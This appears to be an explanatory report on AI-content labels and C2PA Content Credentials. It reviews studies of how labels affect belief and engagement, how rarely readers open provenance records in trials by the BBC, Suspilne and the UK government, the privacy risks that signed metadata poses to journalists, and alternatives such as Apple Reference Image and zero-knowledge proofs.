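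One possible remedy is to label genuine content as well. Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that in the fact-checking research, a "Verified" label on true headlines removed the implied truth effect. YouTube's "captured with a camera" notice is similar, but it confirms only how the video was recorded, whereas the fact-checkers had verified the claim itself. Viewers could make the same mistake as with the meteor.

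### Likes and shares

Some experiments measure what people do with a post instead of what they believe. *Labeling Synthetic Content* found no effect from its labels on engagement, although people responded differently to political and entertainment posts. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) compared real TikTok posts and found that those with an AI disclosure received 7% to 8% fewer likes, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels*.

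Creators who disclose AI may make different videos from those who do not, so the TikTok comparison alone cannot show that the disclosure caused the loss. The researchers therefore added eight preregistered experiments, whose plans they had published in advance. According to a summary by Prolific, which recruits participants for online studies, their explanation is that viewers feel less connected to a creator who seems to have made less effort, and that signs of greater effort can reduce the penalty. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026) also found lower engagement, particularly when AI seemed to have done most of the creative work.

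A 7% effect is easy to miss in a small survey, which may explain part of the disagreement. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that it also gives creators a reason to leave the label off. Fewer shares would be desirable for misinformation, but *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that labels stating only that AI made an image have little effect on people's intention to engage with it. Labels that warn of possible deception discourage sharing more effectively.

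### Why the results differ

Wording accounts for some of the variation. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared labels that describe how content was made with labels that warn of harm. In its American sample, "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27. Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference between "AI-generated" and "Misleading", but a sentence under each heading disclosed the use of AI, so the labels differed less than their headings did.

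A label may also have more effect in a feed that mixes AI and human content than in one where everything comes from AI. Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading AI images, whereas the German feed also contained genuine photographs. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes an older experiment in which people trusted supposedly AI-written Airbnb profiles less, but only when they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI texts.

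A publisher's reason for using AI can soften readers' reactions. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an experiment in which readers responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it wanted to protect somebody's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money. Even with the privacy explanation, they trusted the publisher less than if it had used a photograph.

The studies also differ in timing and samples. The American data date from December 2023 and the German data from April 2025, and people had become more familiar with AI images in between. The average German participant was 31 years old, and only four of the 877 were 65 or older. Researchers also ask different questions, such as whether an event took place, whether a claim is true, or whether a policy is a good idea. A label can easily affect whether people believe an event took place without affecting whether they support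 a policy. Bechmann and colleagues' *Transparency of AI-Generated Content when AI is the Norm* (2026), which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite among the critical literature on labels, is a policy brief, not an experiment.

### Attention supplied by the experimenter

Labels were easier to notice in all these experiments than they are in an ordinary feed. Feng and colleagues showed participants a picture of the provenance display before the second round, and their software scrolled to each post and highlighted it. A couple of participants said they would otherwise have missed the icon. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told everyone that the task was to identify false claims, and told the groups that saw labels that the platform marked images that might come from AI. Clark and Lewandowsky put the warning before the video and excluded people who could not answer a question about what they had watched.

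This is sensible if the aim is to find out what a notice does to somebody who has read it. Its effect on all viewers also depends on how many do. If a notice has no effect on people who overlook it, then roughly

average effect = share who notice it × effect on those who notice it.

If one viewer in ten notices the label, the German estimate of 0.27 standard deviations implies an average effect of 0.027 standard deviations across all viewers. Even fewer viewers see detailed provenance, because they have to notice the icon, open the panel and read it. Many of Feng and colleagues' participants clicked a button for more details, but they had just been asked to assess the pictures. People scrolling through a feed have not been asked to do this, and only records of ordinary use can show how often they open the panel.

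## Whether readers consult provenance in ordinary use

Little public data exists on how often people open provenance records without being asked. LinkedIn, Google and other companies that display these records could count clicks, and verification websites could count visitors, but none appears to have published a rate. The available figures come from a prototype news site, a Japanese image checker, a web crawl and a BBC trial, and each measures something different.

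### How well known the icon is

C2PA wants its icon, a pin with the letters "cr", to become as recognisable as the copyright symbol. There seems to be no public survey of how many people recognise it. Forstner, Lysova and colleagues, in *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, describe awareness of provenance labels as low but give no figure. They asked participants whether they were familiar with trust labels on social media, and someone who knew any platform's labels could answer yes without knowing the C2PA icon.

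Surveys of attitudes are easier to find. Adobe (2024) asked 2,002 American adults about misinformation, and 69% supported attaching attribution details to content on official government websites. *Media Provenance*, by Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues, describes a BBC survey of 200 people in which 89% agreed that showing provenance information with an image was useful. People can hold these opinions without having seen a Content Credential. Adobe and the BBC also promote the technology.

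Recognising the icon would not be enough to protect anyone. Young and colleagues point out that a forger can paste it onto a picture that has no credentials. Clicking on the pasted icon does nothing, but a viewer who never clicks on it cannot tell it from a real one. This trick will become more useful as the icon becomes better known.

### What users see on each platform

C2PA's design guidelines recommend four levels of detail. The first is a small sign that a record exists, the second is a summary, and the other two contain progressively more technical information. C2PA recommends its own icon for the first level but accepts other icons or a few words of text, so the sign can look quite different across platforms that follow the guidelines.

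Young and colleagues compared how five platforms displayed an AI image from Microsoft Designer that had Content Credentials. LinkedIn showed the icon automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the person posting the image chose to disclose that it was made with AI. The upload tests showed that these platforms can also add labels themselves. The table covers four of the five platforms and Google Search.

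| Service | What a user sees first | Steps to the details | What the details contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | The "cr" icon on the image | One click | Whether AI made or edited the image, the program or device, and who issued the credentials and when |
| YouTube | A notice about AI or camera capture, sometimes only in the description | One click, or two if the description is closed | More about the notice |
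| TikTok | An "AI-generated" label | One click | More about the label |
| Instagram | An "AI info" label, sometimes only in the post's description | One click, or two if the label is hidden | More about the label |
| Google Search | An ordinary image result | At least two clicks, through a menu to "About this image" | Whether AI made or edited the image, or a camera captured it |

Of these services, LinkedIn comes closest to showing a file's history, but it gives users only a summary. On TikTok and Instagram, users who click see more information about the label rather than the signed record.

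Someone who wants the full history has to save the file and upload it to a verification website. This works only if the platform left the manifest in place, which none of the eight platforms in The Washington Post's 2025 test did. Readers therefore cannot reach the original record for most pictures on social media.

### How often people open the details

Forstner and colleagues came closest to measuring how often readers click on provenance labels. They built a news site with real articles, recruited 202 people in Britain and the United States, and divided them into four groups. One group saw no labels. The others saw a simplified C2PA label or one of two versions of an "Image Trust Score", which gave the information about a picture a letter grade. Participants chose and read several articles, and those shown a label could click on it or on a question mark beside it for an explanation.

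Few readers consulted the provenance information. The rate was 4.0% for the C2PA label, 2.0% for the coloured score and 6.0% for the black-and-white one. The researchers don't specify whether these are shares of participants or of articles viewed. If they are shares of participants, with about 50 people in each group, they represent two people, one person and three people. Two out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 14%, so the differences are too small to show that readers consulted one label more than another.

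The low overall level is more informative, because nobody had told these participants to check the pictures. Forstner and colleagues suggest that the extra click may have been too much effort, or that people thought they already understood the label. If they did think so, many were wrong, since 44% of those who saw a label took it to show how trustworthy the article was, although it concerned only the image. The measured rate could be too high or too low, because participants were paid to pay attention and used computers, while most of them normally read news on their phones.

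Data from a real checking tool covers only people who already want to check something. Uravation, a Japanese company, analysed 31,734 checks by its AI image checker, according to Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026). The image had C2PA data in 5.8% of the checks, or about 1,840. The tool found no record of AI generation, capture or editing in 87.3%.

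The total shows how often people used this tool, but not what share of the people who came across a doubtful picture did so. The same applies to any total that Google or Adobe might publish for its own checking tools. Ten million checks could come from ten million people, or from a few thousand professionals and some automated software, and nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many people saw the pictures and didn't check them.

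Uravation's data shows why a provenance record is worth reading when there is one. Someone relying on appearance alone would have missed most of the images whose records disclosed generative AI. The tool scored appearance separately, and only 39.9% of these images reached 70, its threshold for "highly likely" to be AI.

Ordinary web images have provenance records far less often. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that by 1 July 2026 an IPTC crawler that downloads images and inspects their metadata had found a C2PA manifest in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%), or about one in 456. The estimate rests on only 15 manifests, but even if the true rate were several times higher, nearly every check would find nothing. People are unlikely to form a habit of checking under those conditions, so low use is not good evidence that they don't care where pictures come from.

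### BBC Verify and the Haiti video

A publisher can avoid some of these problems by showing the record on its own website. The BBC began doing so on 4 March 2024, with pictures and videos that members of the public had posted or sent in. Such files usually arrive without a manifest, so BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, examined them by hand, comparing locations and weather, inspecting metadata and searching for earlier copies. Software then put the team's findings into a manifest and signed it for the BBC.

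Readers could click on a drop-down panel below the picture to see the BBC's own summary of these findings. A second click took them to the Content Credentials website, which checked the signature and the hash.

One of the BBC's first examples of Content Credentials was a video of a shooting in a Haitian cemetery. Journalists verified the video and then used a tool to sign their conclusions, but PetaPixel's *BBC Embraces Content Credentials to Verify Images* (2024) reported the next day that the BBC had verified it "using the Content Credentials tool".

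Those conclusions were partly wrong. In a correction to *Transparency tool launched by BBC Verify* dated 28 March, BBC News said that a social media user had edited in some of the gunfire from an older, unrelated video. The BBC muted the passage and changed its commentary.

The C2PA record was authentic, but someone had added the false gunfire before the BBC signed the file. The hash therefore covered both the gunfire and the genuine pictures, and would have revealed later changes to either. Viewers who trusted the video were relying on the journalists' checks.

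The correction also shows that signed files are hard to correct once people have copied them. The BBC could replace the video on its website, but a copy saved before the change would still match its original manifest. In its press release for the launch, *New technology to show why images and video are genuine*, the BBC promised that the information "stays with the content wherever it goes", and in this case that information would have included the mistake. Revoking the BBC's certificate would have cast doubt on everything else signed with it.

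The BBC's approach still has some merit, because publishing what its journalists checked gives outsiders something specific to challenge. The correction indicates that others alerted the BBC to the edited sound, though the BBC does not say whether the panel played any part.

In *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust*, Marcus (2024) called the panel's launch a "limited trial" that would show whether audiences found the information valuable, and promised to share findings. The main published result is in *Does provenance build trust?* (Monday and Strappelli, 2024). Of 1,200 people who answered three multiple-choice questions, 83% trusted the media more after seeing the credentials and 96% found them useful.

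These people chose to respond, and Bevan and colleagues explain that the trial collected feedback from users who interacted with the feature, so readers who scrolled past it are not counted. Neither publication reports how many readers saw the panel, opened it or followed the link. As a hypothetical example, if 200,000 readers saw the panel, 6,000 opened it and 1,200 of those answered, the 83% would be about 1,000 people, or one reader in 200. The BBC's separate audience research, which did not depend on volunteers of this kind, found a "primarily neutral" effect on trust. IPTC's *What is Media Provenance?*, a page written largely by the BBC, calls the response to the trial "very positive" but gives no figures.

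### Suspilne in Ukraine

Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, introduced Content Credentials on its website in July 2026, according to CEETV's *Suspilne launches beta version of C2PA content authenticity verification technology* (9 July 2026). Readers click a "cr" mark to see who published a photo and what changes were made to it. The beta version covers only photos so far, with audio and video to follow.

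Suspilne Ukraine's use of C2PA is technically more complete than the BBC's trial. The broadcaster passed C2PA's conformance programme, and a second certificate identifies it as the publisher. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two professional cameras that sign their photos, so some pictures can have a record from the moment of capture. Two cameras are very few for a national broadcaster, and the signed history of photos from other cameras has to start after capture.

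Suspilne's managers say that people can now quickly distinguish its original content from synthetic content, and that they want provenance to become familiar to millions of users. In a statement published by CEETV on 20 July, the BBC said that tests were still under way to make sure users understand the information before Suspilne extends it to audio and video. Neither announcement includes test results, the number of signed photos or the share of readers who click on the mark.

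A wartime broadcaster would be an especially useful place to measure how often readers click on provenance information. Its audience has a strong reason to ask whether a picture is real, so a low click rate there would be more discouraging than on an entertainment site.

### The British government's trial

The British government announced on 6 October 2026 that it would test C2PA's Content Credentials on some of its digital content over the following weeks. It says the public, journalists and fact-checkers can use free tools such as Adobe's Inspect to find out who made an item, whether anyone edited it or used AI, and whether it came from an official channel.

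Using Inspect takes more effort than the BBC or Suspilne requires of readers. They have to suspect an item, get hold of the file, know that Inspect exists and upload the file there. Even then, they will often find no record because the trial covers only some content.

The government also promises that the credentials help people check that nobody has changed an item "in a misleading way", but a validator cannot determine whether a change is misleading.

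The announcement contains no target, no method for measuring use and no results. It would be straightforward to publish how many items were signed, how many people viewed them and how many checked one, although the last figure would have to come from Adobe or another operator of a checking tool.

### Picture editors, fact-checkers and courts

Professionals have better opportunities to use provenance than the public. A picture editor often receives a file directly from a photographer or an agency, before any social media platform has processed it. The editor also handles fewer pictures and is paid to check them.

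News organisations are building systems on this basis. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, announced that the service its members' editors use to share news now attaches a signed manifest to images (EBU, 2024). In September 2025 BBC researchers described their first trial of a Sony C2PA video camera, which signs footage as it records. In Norway, a joint media industry project aimed to have C2PA in 80% of newsrooms by the end of 2026, according to Bevan and colleagues. The project could meet this installation target even if no editor ever rejected a picture because of its provenance record.

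小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, a report on an October conference in Tokyo, finds that more of the photos reaching broadcasters now have C2PA data and that the system has begun to work in practice. But most news-specific editing software does not support C2PA, so a broadcaster can lose the record during its own editing. The report advises newsrooms, among other things, to measure what proportion of credentials survive production, a more basic question than how often anyone reads them.

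None of this shows that professionals rely on credentials more than the public does. In the BBC's trial, the journalists wrote the records and used older methods to decide what was true. There is even less evidence about fact-checkers and courts. The British government invites fact-checkers to use its credentials, but that does not show that they do, and there seem to be no public figures on how often courts have considered a Content Credential or given it weight. Professionals do have a practical advantage when a record is missing, because a picture editor can ask the photographer for the original file, while someone who sees the same picture in a feed usually cannot.

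## Risks to privacy and access

A picture editor who receives a photograph of police violence wants to know who took it, when and where, and the police may want to know the same. *Provenance Without Surveillance*, by the Meta engineers Chandramouli, Jain and Ravi (2026), describes provenance as "inherently dual-use" because metadata that makes content more accountable can also expose a person's identity, device or way of working. They add that the risk depends on the content. An AI-generated image of a lighthouse has no location to reveal, but a photograph retouched with an AI tool may still carry the camera model, place and time.

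### How a record can identify its maker

Provenance metadata identifies someone most directly through an identity assertion, an optional statement in which a person or organisation names themselves. Location coordinates can be nearly as direct. If a record shows that a camera was in a particular house at 23:40, a neighbour can probably name the person who was using it.

A certificate can identify people without naming them. Suppose a camera signs every photograph with the same certificate. If its owner posts a picture of her cat under her own name and later publishes pictures of a banned protest anonymously, anyone can link the protest pictures to her by comparing the certificates. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (2026), a blog post that Microsoft presents as part of its provenance research, discusses this problem of linkable certificates.

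Harmless technical details can have the same effect in combination. Suppose that 200,000 people in a city own cameras, that one in 1,000 of them has a certain model, and that one in 20 edits with a certain old version of a program. If the two choices are unrelated, a record that mentions both fits about

200,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/20 = 10

people. The times and places of a few more pictures could reduce the ten to one. Removing the record does not always help, since each sensor leaves a faint noise pattern that can link two photographs without any metadata.

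Signing can also leave traces on other people's servers. A time-stamp authority receives only a hash, which reveals nothing about an unpublished picture. But once the photographer publishes the file, the authority can compute the same hash from the signature inside it. If the authority keeps a log, it can then look up the hash and find the internet address that sent the request. The human rights organisation WITNESS objects that C2PA's specifications do not require software to ask users for consent or tell them about such requests, according to passages from its *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (June 2026) quoted in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*.

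### The filmmaker's clip

In one of the WITNESS report's seven invented scenarios, quoted at length by Techdirt, a documentary filmmaker's foreign distributors require her to use C2PA-enabled software. During installation, the program asks for her name, email address and country. By default, it then uses an identity assertion to attach her account details to every file she exports. She could switch this off in an advanced menu, but she has never opened that menu, which is written for people who know the C2PA specifications.

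Near the end of production, she happens to film managers confronting workers who are organising without official recognition. She exports the clip and sends it anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad, but the file contains her name.

The danger to her depends on where the organisation publishes the clip. If it posts the clip on social media, the platform will probably strip the manifest, which in this case protects her. If it puts the original file on its own website, anyone with a free validator can read her name. A name in an ordinary metadata field would expose her too, but she could plausibly say that somebody else had typed it in, which is harder to do with a signed record.

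The organisation could delete the manifest, which would also destroy the evidence of the clip's origin, or redact only the identity assertion. Either measure would affect only the copies the organisation controls. If the editing program had also stored the manifest in a repository and watermarked the clip, a viewer could use the watermark to recover the original manifest, including her name.

Provenance metadata can also help identify a source without naming it. In one scenario, a human rights organisation signs its public archive with its own identity, but leaves its identity out of footage from a conflict zone to protect its staff. Both sets of files carry the signature of the same little-used tool. A government that searches an index of C2PA records can match them, then use the organisation's known presence in the region to identify it as the likely source of the footage. The organisation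 would be harder to identify if thousands of other people there used the same tool.

Governments could also demand names openly. WITNESS points out that a law could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work may carry verified credentials, without any change to the C2PA specifications. It thinks the more likely danger in the near term may be a well-meaning regulator who requires C2PA without understanding the consequences. The current marking rules in the EU and California do not require creators' names.

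### Predicted and documented harm

Kaye and Dixon raised similar concerns in their September 2025 review, for which Kaye interviewed people about C2PA. The World Privacy Forum explains that cameras and media software can automatically generate precise locations and details about creators, and that C2PA is designed to build a chain of such data as a file moves between programs. Fortune (2025) reports the group's warning that this data can connect to commercial, government and even biometric identity systems. The review did not cover the conformance programme, which had opened three months earlier, so it is better evidence of what the format permits than of what approved products do.

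According to C2PA's harms modelling, a task force rated the severity, scale, likelihood, frequency and impact of possible harms after consulting experts within the coalition and drawing on earlier work by WITNESS, a coalition member. One entry in C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* describes governments using manifest repositories to track content and enforce laws that restrict free expression, including laws that make journalists register. The task force rated this harm "high" on four of the five measures and "moderate" on the other. These ratings are the task force's judgements rather than counts of incidents.

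*Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems*, a conference paper on newsrooms, demonstrates how careless implementation in a publisher's workflow can disclose sensitive details about journalists in the field, who may be in physical danger if their identity, location or equipment becomes known. The demonstration does not show that anyone has used such a leak to find a journalist.

Photo metadata had caused harm before C2PA existed. In December 2012, Vice published a picture of John McAfee, a software entrepreneur who was evading Belizean police. The file's Exif coordinates showed that he was in Guatemala, where the authorities arrested him a few days later. The case makes the location risk credible, but it involved no signed record and does not indicate how often C2PA records will expose people.

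### C2PA's safeguards

C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions*, written for an early version of the standard, states that C2PA workflows require no sensitive information. The protections it lists include anonymous signing, signing under a pseudonym and redaction, and it refers designers to guidance on preventing accidental disclosure. Version 2.0 later moved identity out of the core standard, along with all metadata assertions that could identify people or organisations (IPTC, 2025).

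These measures help people who know about them. In the filmmaker's case, the company that wrote the software could choose whether to include identity, and it set the default for her. C2PA could address this by requiring conforming products to leave identity assertions off until the user turns them on.

Certificates pose a different problem, because a manifest has to be signed with one even if it names nobody. Manufacturers can share them out in several ways:

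| Who uses the certificate | What viewers can connect through it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy of a product | Only the product | If somebody steals the key, all users' pictures lose credibility |
| One device | All pictures from that device | One picture under the owner's name can identify the rest |
| One picture | Nothing | The authority may know which device requested it, and revocation lists grow long |

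Google chose the last option for the Pixel 10. *Privacy for C2PA signers* notes that this stops viewers from linking a user's pictures, but Google, as the issuer, can still link them.

Microsoft, a founder of C2PA, acknowledges that a signer's identity could expose creators to retaliation, coercion or tracking. WITNESS supports provenance technology but does not think technical safeguards are enough. When it launched its report in Geneva on 8 July 2026, it also called for rules on governance and accountability. WITNESS's *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (2025), which draws on its work inside C2PA, recommends building human rights into the governance of standards bodies, including civil society in them and carrying out thorough harm assessments.

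### Apple Reference Image

Apple's alternative removes the photographer's certificate from the published picture. Apple (2026) introduced Reference Image on 15 September as an optional camera mode for the iPhone 18 Pro. It works roughly as follows, according to Apple's description as quoted by Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*:

1. The phone regularly requests a signed time-stamp, on average every 15 minutes, and keeps the latest one.
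2. When the user takes a picture, the phone creates a "digital negative", a protected copy of the sensor's data.
3. The phone requests a second time-stamp. The signature on the negative covers the sensor data and both time-stamps.
4. If the user wants a reference image, the phone uploads the negative to Apple's Private Cloud Compute. These servers reconstruct the colours, adjust the tones and compress the result. Outside experts can examine the software that does this.
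5. Apple's signing service signs the finished picture.

Every reference image therefore has the same signer, and a viewer learns only that some recent iPhone took it. The two time-stamps also give more information than C2PA's usual one:

*t*₁ ≤ picture taken ≤ *t*₂

The earlier time limit can reveal that a photograph signed today is old, unless the forger has rephotographed it from a screen. The interval between the earlier and later limits depends on when the device has a network connection, so a reporter who is offline from Monday to Thursday would get an interval of about three days.

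In exchange, the photographer has to rely on Apple. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) objected that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Apple can revoke all photos from one sensor, which suggests that some part of its system can connect them. Schneier (2026) writes in *Apple's Verified Photography System* that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone. Apple says it designed the system to avoid any public association between such images. Both statements could be true if only Apple can make the connection.

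Apple also criticises C2PA for tying pictures to a public identity, either a person's or a device's. This objection is fair for a camera with a single certificate, but much less so for the Pixel 10. C2PA can also record who edited a picture and how, whereas a reference image authenticates only what the sensor captured. A newspaper that crops a reference image would presumably have to provide the original for comparison.

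Access is also limited, since the user needs a new, expensive phone. Gizmodo reported that Reference Image was not available in China at launch, and that users in the European Union could view and develop such images but not capture them. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27*, based on a test version, found that the system did not appear to use C2PA, so it is unclear whether other companies' tools will be able to read it.

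Gregory, who works at WITNESS, nevertheless welcomed the feature. He and his colleagues began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago, after people dismissed real footage from places such as Syria as fake. They discussed the idea with Apple around 2016.

### Proofs that hide the signer or the place

Cryptography offers a way to do without a trusted cloud. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. Let *m* be a C2PA claim. A camera could prove that it knows a certificate *c*, containing the public key *k*, and two signatures *s*₁ and *s*₂ for which both of these checks succeed:

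Verify(authority's public key, *c*, *s*₁)

Verify(*k*, *m*, *s*₂)

The proof shows that a recognised authority issued the certificate and that its holder signed this claim. The validator receives the claim and the proof, but not *c*, *k* or the signatures, so it cannot link the picture to others from the same camera.

The draft *C2PA Signer Privacy* gives the example of a reporter who wants to disclose her news organisation but not her name. The organisation does not want to be able to identify her, because a government could then force it to.

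Hiding the certificate requires more computation on the camera, and existing validators would need new software. Revocation also becomes harder because a validator cannot look up a certificate it never sees, so the camera must also prove that its certificate is not on the revocation list. If a forger extracts a key, nobody can find the resulting forgeries by searching for their shared certificate. Merrill and Scheffler's *Anonymous C2PA*, published in November 2026, examines whether anonymous provenance is feasible for very large numbers of images.

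The same type of proof can hide part of an assertion. C2PA's redaction removes a location completely, which may be more than a photographer wants if the location is what makes the picture newsworthy. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) presents a prototype that proves a picture was taken near a public reference point. If *p* is the secret position, *q* the reference point and *r* the permitted distance, the proof establishes

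‖*p* − *q*‖ ≤ *r*

without revealing *p*. With *q* in a city's main square and *r* set to two kilometres, the photographer could be one of many thousands of people. In a desert, the same radius might contain only her. The proof also inherits any error in the signed coordinates, so a camera that recorded a false position would produce a valid proof about the wrong place.

The calculation also applies to image fingerprints. If someone copies a watermark from one picture into another to reuse the first picture's record, the two pictures' fingerprints will be far apart. The proof can show this without publishing the original fingerprint.

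### Who can get a recognised signature

Most photographers do not buy a C2PA certificate themselves. The maker of the phone or program obtains it and recovers the cost through the product's price or a licence like Sony's. A small publisher can also avoid buying a certificate by exporting its pictures from someone else's conforming software, but the signature then identifies the software and not the publisher. To be recognised under its own name, the publisher can apply to IPTC's Verified News Publisher programme, though only validators that use IPTC's list will recognise the result.

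A publisher or programmer who builds a new signing tool must also pass the conformance programme and then obtain certificates. Much of the cost is the same for everyone. If that part were €2,000 a year, an agency that signed 200,000 pictures a year would pay one cent per picture, while a local newspaper that signed 200 would pay €10.

Open-source tools face a further difficulty, because a developer cannot hide a signing key in code that anyone can read and change. The tool has to sign on a protected server or prove that the user is running an unmodified copy. Proofmode Capture, an open-source phone app from the Guardian Project, has passed the conformance programme, so the difficulty can be overcome. But on Android the app requires Google's Play Integrity service, which checks apps and devices. A user who modifies the code may fail that check, and so may someone using a privacy-focused version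 of Android that Google has not certified.

Established companies had an easier start. No desktop program, including Photoshop, had passed the programme by mid-2026, but Adobe could keep signing with its certificates on the interim list, which new competitors can no longer join.

### Whether unsigned work will be ranked lower

Exclusion would matter more if platforms favoured signed content. *Privacy for C2PA signers* says they may, and compares this with the web's move to encrypted connections. Google began favouring encrypted sites in its search results in 2014, and its Chrome browser has marked unencrypted sites "Not secure" since 2018. Small websites could adapt because Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, issues free certificates after automatically checking that the applicant controls the web address. C2PA's authorities have to establish that a product has passed the conformance programme,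 which is much harder to automate.

Kaye and Dixon's warning that a missing record can count against a file applies here too. C2PA's own assessment lists a related harm, "epistemic injustice", in which unequal access to the technology affects whose accounts people hear and believe. For example, a villager with an old phone may have the only footage of a massacre, while the army that committed it can afford cameras that sign their footage.

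Few web images have C2PA records, so a platform could hardly demote all unsigned pictures now. It is easier to imagine a narrower preference, such as a news agency examining signed submissions first.

The coalition replies that its specifications are open and voluntary, and it asks people not to distrust media that lacks credentials. *Due Diligence Actions* also says that continuing harm assessments should help the coalition address obstacles on older devices and operating systems. But C2PA does not control how platforms rank content, and its conformance programme assesses products, not ranking policies. If a large platform favoured signed pictures, some photographers could be unable to reach an audience without signing, even though C2PA's rules would still treat signing as voluntary.
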